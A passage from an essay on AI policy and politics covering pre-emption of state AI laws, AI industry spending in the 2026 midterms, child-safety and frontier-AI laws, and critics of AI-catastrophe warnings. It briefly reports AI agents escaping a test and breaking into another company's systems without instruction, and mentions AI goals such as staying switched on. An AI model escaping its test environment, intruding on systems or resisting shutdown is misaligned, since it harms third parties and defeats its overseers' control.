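States have passed most AI laws, so AI companies have tried to get the federal government to override them with federal law or policy, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years.

Parents' groups, Common Sense Media and the youth-led group Encode campaigned against the proposal to block state AI laws, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a long-time advocate of children's online safety, first negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have blocked state laws for five years. It exempted child-safety laws, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this condition would make the exemption almost useless. Blackburn withdrew her support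 a day later, saying that Congress could not block the states before it had passed protections of its own.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the measure. The margin overstates the opposition, because once Blackburn had changed sides, the measure's supporters had little reason to go on record in a losing vote. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, there is evidence that the child-safety campaigners contributed, since they argued for protecting state laws and Blackburn, whose switch decided the matter, gave the same reason. But they had powerful allies, and the governors also wanted to protect their own authority.

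Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them but leave child-safety laws alone. Republicans had evidently learned that attacking child-safety laws was unpopular.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the bill would also put existing federal programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

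The industry is still asking for a single national rulebook. But by late November Congress was considering a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor sets minimum requirements and lets states add to them, so it would give companies new duties without freeing them from existing state ones.

### Money in the 2026 elections

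Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, close to the $190 million that Raskin mentioned. The total includes money from Anthropic, which supports groups that want stronger safety rules, so it does not measure only spending against regulation.

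The main group against state regulation, Leading the Future, got $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and as much again from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First. Using a tracker of federal election spending, Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that groups wanting stronger rules spent $44.4 million and groups wanting lighter ones spent $27.9 million.

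The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. The industry super PAC Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

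Party explains Leading the Future's and Public First's results in November better than AI does. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general election races that Gage counts. Of the candidates Gage names as backed by Public First, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won.

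Two other groups attacked 11 candidates for being close to the AI industry, and all 11 lost. Gage warns that most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' spending from that of the swing to the Democrats.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern when she included the cryptocurrency industry. The two industries together spent $250 million, and in races where the money could have made a difference, most of it went to losing candidates. She argues that a group can report an impressive success rate by backing candidates who were always going to win.

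Analysts disagree about how much AI influenced voters. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that it did not decide most votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credited the Democrats' victory to anxiety about AI. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but voters can name several major factors when a pollster asks about each one. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest a middle position, that AI touched on the issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

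Voters were clearest about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Center had no documented role in the candidates' results. As an American charity, it may not support or oppose candidates, and the groups that did got their money from other sources.

The election may still help the Center's cause. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale advises companies to expect more congressional investigations and to check that their voluntary promises match what they tell regulators.

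### The movement and its roadmap

The Center is a small part of the movement behind these laws. Common Sense Media advises parents and also sponsors bills. Encode, which began as a student group in 2020, is now an experienced lobbying organisation. Parents who have lost children give evidence that no policy analyst can match. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which is behind the declaration Harris cites, brings churches, unions and conservatives into the movement. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes the "strange bedfellows" that opposition to AI has brought together.

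Such a broad alliance can block a bill more easily than it can write one. Opponents of pre-emption only had to agree that states should keep their powers. To pass a law on advanced AI, people who variously fear extinction, job losses or sexualised chatbots have to agree on which problem the law should address first.

The Human Movement's seven principles come from the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap*, a report on how companies and governments should build, deploy and govern AI. The policy team describes proposals for laws, product design and social norms under each one in Center for Humane Technology's *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. Some of the principles have made much more progress than others:

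| Principle | Closest result so far |
|---|---|
| Build AI safely and transparently, with the burden of proof on the builder | State laws require some companies to publish safety plans, but not to prove safety |
| Companies owe the public a duty of care | The Garcia ruling, and a liability bill in Congress |
| Design AI for human well-being | Laws on companion chatbots |
| Do not automate away meaningful work | No comparable law |
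| Agree international limits | No binding agreement |

The principles on liability and design have had the most success, and these are the areas where the Center provided expert help in court. But they were also the easiest to advance, because lawyers and legislators could adapt existing product-safety laws.

### Have children's harms come first?

Rules on visible harm to children came before rules on the most capable systems, often called frontier AI, in New York but not in California. The dates therefore give mixed support to the idea that pressure wins rules on harm to children first.

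| State law | Date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companions | Signed May 2025 | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind users that they are talking to an AI |
| California, frontier AI (SB 53) | Signed 29 September 2025 | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers |
| California, companion chatbots (SB 243) | Signed 13 October 2025 | Disclosure, suicide procedures and safeguards for minors |
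| New York, frontier AI (RAISE Act) | Signed December 2025 | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| New York, companion chatbots for minors | Passed by the legislature June 2026 | Do not offer them to under-18s |

California's chatbot law took less time to win than its frontier law, SB 53, though Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks earlier. He signed the chatbot law less than a year after Garcia's suit. Almost 20 months passed between the introduction of the state's first frontier bill, SB 1047, and the signing of SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after most of the industry had opposed it.

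The laws differ more in what they require companies to do. A chatbot company has to change its product, and under New York's bill it could not offer some products to children. A frontier developer has to write down how it manages catastrophic risks, follow that plan and report what goes wrong, but it does not need permission to release a model. California lets a harmed user sue a chatbot company, while only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under most of the frontier law. Social pressure has therefore led to stricter rules to protect children, although those rules have not always come earlier.

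The movement made a documented contribution to SB 53. Encode was an official sponsor of the bill, which in California means it helped develop and promote the legislation. Anthropic also endorsed the bill, which was easier for a company to accept than SB 1047 because Anthropic and its main competitors were already publishing safety plans.

Some companies prefer new rules for frontier AI to new rules for everyday harms. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* describes Google's proposal to create a special regulator for the most advanced systems and leave more familiar harms largely to existing laws. Campaigners have achieved roughly the opposite in the states, which suggests that their pressure partly explains the difference.

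The EU, by contrast, went from scandal to ban in less than a year. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children. Legislators then expanded an amendment to the AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which create fake nude pictures of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

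The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties had been due to start.

"High-risk" here refers to what people use a system for, not how capable it is. The EU has had separate duties for the most capable models since August 2025, well before the nudification ban, so Europe did not simply regulate to protect children first either. The visibility of the harm explains the pattern better. Victims of nudification could see what had happened and show it to others, but someone rejected for a job by an algorithm may never know that it made the decision. Legislators find it easier to give companies more time when there is no victim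 to testify.

Hashim expects the US Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that requires developers to test their most powerful models and get approval for them. Democrats were on course for 56 Senate seats when he wrote, so they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 29 Republicans in the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign the bill, which would require something close to the proof of safety that Harris and Raskin requested in 2023.

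## Do such warnings help AI companies or hide present harms?

Some of Harris and Raskin's fiercest critics share their distrust of AI companies and also want the companies to answer for the harm they cause. But these critics think talk of an alien or godlike machine flatters its makers and makes the public forget the people AI is already hurting. Other critics object to the alarm itself or question why former insiders get to raise it.

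### Free advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) gives his definition as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A company exaggerates what its product can do, a critic believes it and adds that the product is terrifying, and investors hear the same exaggeration from both.

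Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* links the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering investors. Doctorow means the overblown claim that Meta can make people buy almost anything. Anyone who warns that Facebook controls minds is vouching for that claim, and *The Social Dilemma* came close to doing so when it showed men at a console steering a teenage boy.

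The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply a similar argument to AI in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They told KQED that "boosters", who promote AI, and "doomers", who fear it will destroy humanity, are alike in assuming that AI is a single, enormously powerful force. They would prefer people to ask which task a particular system automates and who benefits. Eye magazine quotes their complaint that people who claim to worry about humanity's future should be trying to cut carbon emissions, but are building ever larger models that use more energy. That is a fair criticism of AI laboratories, but the Center for Humane Technology does not build models.

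The charge that such warnings are hype was strong in 2023. When Harris told an audience that ChatGPT had taught itself research-grade chemistry, he made OpenAI's product sound better than it was. But since Bender and Hanna's book went to press in late 2024, AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and beaten debate champions at persuasion, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. Critics no longer have to rely on companies' claims to say that AI is powerful.

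Vinsel made a related argument in *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review), advising business forecasters to focus on the present because their record is bad. I​t is bad, but the most striking recent errors were underestimates of AI's ability in mathematics, so the record is also a reason to distrust confident reassurance.

Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin in September 2026, accepts that Anthropic's worried researchers are sincere but argues that they slip between two meanings of "goal". He says a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, because its engineers built it to behave in a regular way. Yet the researchers, he argues, treat those goals as causes that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. The distinction is a useful check on phrases like Raskin's "sociopathic geniuses". It is less reassuring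 about the damage, since Hugging Face had to deal with the intruders whether or not they had goals in Seymour's stricter sense.

Accurate warnings can still help a company. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Paul Barrett (2026) accepts that the July hacking episode happened but calls the chief executives' talk of doom a "misdirection play". He thinks it hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and holds off government oversight. He cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, who warned on 3 September that the company's next models would be "sobering for everybody", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who published a 3,800-word essay on 12 September calling for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. Barrett advises Amodei to go ahead and slow down his own company.

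If Barrett is right, we would expect executives who talk about doom to also resist binding rules. OpenAI fits fairly well, because its president gave heavily to the main campaign group against state regulation. Anthropic fits less well. It endorsed California's frontier AI law, though that law mostly required what the company was already doing, and it funded campaigns to elect supporters of stronger rules.

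Barrett does not mention Harris and Raskin, but their claim that no company can stop the race alone may help the executives, who can quote it as a reason to carry on. Jacobin describes an older form of this excuse, that responsible people must build the dangerous machine before worse people do. The excuse does not cover every precaution. A company that halts training alone may lose to its rivals, but it can secure its test networks without their permission. Barrett's example is a testing standard that would stop experimental models from getting into other companies' servers.

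The rules a speaker asks for are another sign of whether a warning helps a company. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre that studies the power of technology companies, noticed that OpenAI always qualified its requests for regulation. It wanted rules only for artificial general intelligence or for models above some threshold, which excluded everything it was already selling. Since 2023, Harris and Raskin have asked for liability and proof of safety, which would apply to products already on sale and would cost OpenAI money if legislators required them.

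Warnings about AI may also bring income to the critics who make them. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* presents Harris as "Exhibit A" among people who make a career out of AI panic. Harris tells audiences to look at the incentives, so he can hardly object to questions about his own. The Center depends on donations, and frightened donors may give more. That is a reason to check its figures, several of which needed checking, but the same reason applies equally to charities that warn about cancer or floods.

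### The competition for attention

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial argued that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss risk in public, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." It replies with a principle from risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study catastrophe, but a committee that spends an hour on extinction has an hour less for present harms, such as an algorithm wrongly rejecting job applicants.

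Branko Marcetic makes the charge of distraction more bluntly in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), and connects it with hype. He argues that people who hear that AI is immensely capable are more willing to use it in hospitals and wars, and more likely to accept its answer when it is wrong, so an exaggerated warning can cause some of the present harm as well as hide it. This is plausible, but a warning that stressed how unreliable the models are would have the opposite effect, and Harris and Raskin give both kinds.

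Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi designed experiments to test part of this charge directly, and published them in PNAS in April 2025. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

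People then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, those who read about it should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
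|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Significance if they happened (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Significance if they happened (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

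P is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, about 3.5 of the hypotheses (69 × 0.05) would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction theory predicts. The only clear result is from the first study, where reading about catastrophe made people think AI slightly *more* capable of causing immediate harm. The one fall is fairly large and narrowly misses the threshold for statistical significance, but it did not reappear in the bigger third study. It also comes from an odd measure. People in the third study rated a catastrophe, if it happened, as about as significant as the immediate harms, which suggests that many of them weren't picturing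 human extinction.

The study is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or jobs. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But the study asked for ratings, and people can rate every danger highly without choosing between them. Editors, research funders and legislators have limited space, money and time, so distraction would do the most damage among them. The volunteers also gave their ratings right after reading five headlines, and years of coverage could affect readers differently.

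There is less evidence about legislators. California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risks and another on companion chatbots within two weeks in 2025, so neither kept the other from becoming law. Barrett describes a meeting in New Jersey in September 2026 where his neighbours asked their representative about both data centres and machines that improve themselves. He was writing days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when one might have expected people to talk only about extinction.

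The charge of hiding present harms applies less to Harris and Raskin than to most people who warn about catastrophe. They spent much of the 2023 talk on scams, fake voices and Snapchat's chatbot, and the Center's best-documented achievement is its work on the death of a 14-year-old. But both men have since shifted their focus towards catastrophe, and the Center is too small to give both subjects its full attention.

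### Alarm and clear thinking

Steven Levy, an editor at Wired, heard Harris and Raskin's presentation in March 2023 and wrote a column called "How to Start an AI Panic". Techdirt quotes a passage in which Levy agreed that companies should be thoughtful about releasing AI, but found it "hard to think clearly if it’s presented as the apocalypse". According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, Levy compared *The Social Dilemma* to *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s film about the horrors of marijuana that audiences now watch as a comedy.

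Harris and Raskin respond to such criticism by saying they want clarity rather than fear, in line with Harris's slogan that clarity generates agency. Someone who sees a real danger clearly may well be frightened, so the fear doesn't refute them. Their mistakes are harder to reconcile with that response, because a speaker who aims only at clarity should sometimes understate a danger by mistake. Their best-known errors, about chemistry, nine-year-olds and what researchers had said about extinction, all made AI sound more powerful or more dangerous than the evidence supported.

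Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of the campaign, has the same complaint about *The AI Doc*. Weiss-Blatt quotes a comment that Daniel Roher is a fantastic storyteller but is too gentle with the people he interviews, and concludes that the film "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it". Harder questions would have made the film clearer and probably more convincing to people who did not already agree with it.

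In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) is more worried about what alarmed governments will do. He thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. He sees AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, rather than a single thing to regulate. How quickly Australia's parliament passed its social media ban gives him some support.

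He also quotes in support Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". But she ends the same post by writing that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws." Khan was arguing that governments shouldn't wait for new laws, not that new laws are unnecessary.

The comparison with Covid can support either side. Governments made some bad rules in a hurry in 2020, but many had also waited too long. If infections double every three days, a government that waits two weeks faces about 25 times as many (2^(14/3) ≈ 25). Nobody knows whether the dangers of AI will grow that way. Congress has not rushed to regulate AI, and more than three and a half years after Harris and Raskin's talk, it has still not passed a general law on it.

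Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, works on eight of the copyright lawsuits against AI companies and has no wish to protect those companies. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he nevertheless rejects what he calls the "Skynet fallacy", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He says such scenarios are "primarily a vessel for fear" and don't lead to realistic policy. He grants that AI has already hacked its way out of a test, but considers it less plausible that an AI will design a supervirus.

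He examines three proposals from a New York Times opinion article that imagined both:

- A global ban on AI research. Butterick replies that no country will make itself poorer when so much of its capital is already in AI, and that a ban would do nothing about the powerful models people can already download.
- Investigators like those who examine air crashes. He points out that America's crash investigators make a difference because a separate agency can impose rules on airlines, and AI has no such agency.
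- A public register of large training runs, modelled on air traffic control. The government manages the airspace, he says, but AI companies train private models in private data centres, so forcing them to publish the details would be legally difficult.

These objections are useful, but they concern money, enforcement and property, and would apply equally to an article about fraud. Fear of catastrophe has also produced some modest but practical law, such as California's and New York's rules on frontier AI. Biden's 2023 order included something like the register, though companies had to inform the government but not the public.

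Butterick thinks America already has laws against malicious software and lacks only prosecutors willing to use them on AI companies. If so, Lind's reliance on existing law is optimistic. The law may also have a gap. The main federal statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally break into computers. When agents leave a test and attack another company without anyone telling them to, it is unclear whose intention a prosecutor would have to prove.

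Whether warnings make people act is a separate question from whether they are justified. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health did raise concern. The study predates the resignations and hacking incidents of 2026, which may have made catastrophe easier to imagine. Even so, the Center has had more effect with one family's lawsuit than with warnings of human extinction, which is consistent with the study's findings.

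### Who gets heard

Maria Farrell, a writer who has worked for years with digital rights groups, described the "prodigal techbro" in a 2020 essay for The Conversationalist. In the biblical parable, a son wastes his inheritance, ends up starving and sorry for what he did, and comes home to a feast, while his brother, who stayed to work the farm, gets nothing. Farrell's techbro makes his money at Google or Facebook, discovers that the company is harmful, and returns to book deals and TED talks without first suffering or feeling sorry.

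Farrell uses Harris as one of her examples and says she is glad of his work. She complains on behalf of people who never needed to repent, such as Nighat Dad, who defends women and dissidents online in Pakistan, Gus Hosein of Privacy International, and Bianca Wylie, who helped slow down a Google sister company's plan for a district of Toronto. She asks why anyone would do the right thing from the start if the rewards go to those who join the company first and criticise it later.

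Harris only partly fits the type, because he circulated his slides inside Google in 2013 and left at the end of 2015, before most of the public had turned against the technology companies. But Raskin illustrated Farrell's point when he overlooked the researchers studying AI's harms who also attended the Senate's 2023 forum.

Former insiders know things that outsiders can't find out. Frances Haugen had Facebook's documents, and Harris knew how designers at Google thought about notifications. But on AI, Harris and Raskin mostly pass on what other insiders have told them. Their work on social media gave them a larger audience than many people who study AI directly have.

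The coverage of Coxon raises the same problem. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it odd that a 27-year-old junior researcher set off an international argument by repeating what others had said for years. He thinks journalists assumed that the people who build a technology must know best, and he quotes Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". An employee of Anthropic is a good witness to how its models behave in tests and how its managers respond, but a historian or a trade unionist may know more about how a society would cope with such models.

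Farrell's second complaint is that the prodigal techbro "doesn’t want structural change". Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel had made this case at length in a 2018 Guardian essay, available on Pocket as *Why Silicon Valley Can’t Fix Itself*. They argued that Harris and his colleagues, whom they called "tech humanists", blamed bad design for problems caused by a few billionaires owning the services everyone uses. At the time, the Center was advising people to turn their phone screens grey and charge their phones outside the bedroom.

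Their best evidence was Facebook's adoption of Harris's own slogan, "time well spent", which Zuckerberg announced as the company's goal in January 2018. Changes to its feed had already cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. But the company was replacing passive viewing with exchanges between friends, which it uses to infer how close two people are, choose what they see and target advertisements at them. Facebook could therefore earn more from each hour while sounding humane. Documents that Haugen later leaked included warnings from its own staff that the new feed rewarded angry posts. Even *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, a reply that disputes the essay's philosophy, agrees that companies could easily absorb this kind of criticism.

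The Center's later work on liability answers part of this criticism. Unlike adopting a slogan, complying with a court order or paying damages can cut into a company's profits. After Megan Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18, giving up a whole group of customers. Harris has also called for prison sentences, which is not the kind of reassurance Farrell had in mind.

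Tarnoff and Weigel's point about ownership still stands. After a lawsuit, the same executives and investors still own the models and decide what to build next. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have such power over the future, whether or not AI could cause extinction. Liability makes companies pay for some of the damage but leaves them with that power. A company that expects to be worth trillions may be willing to pay.
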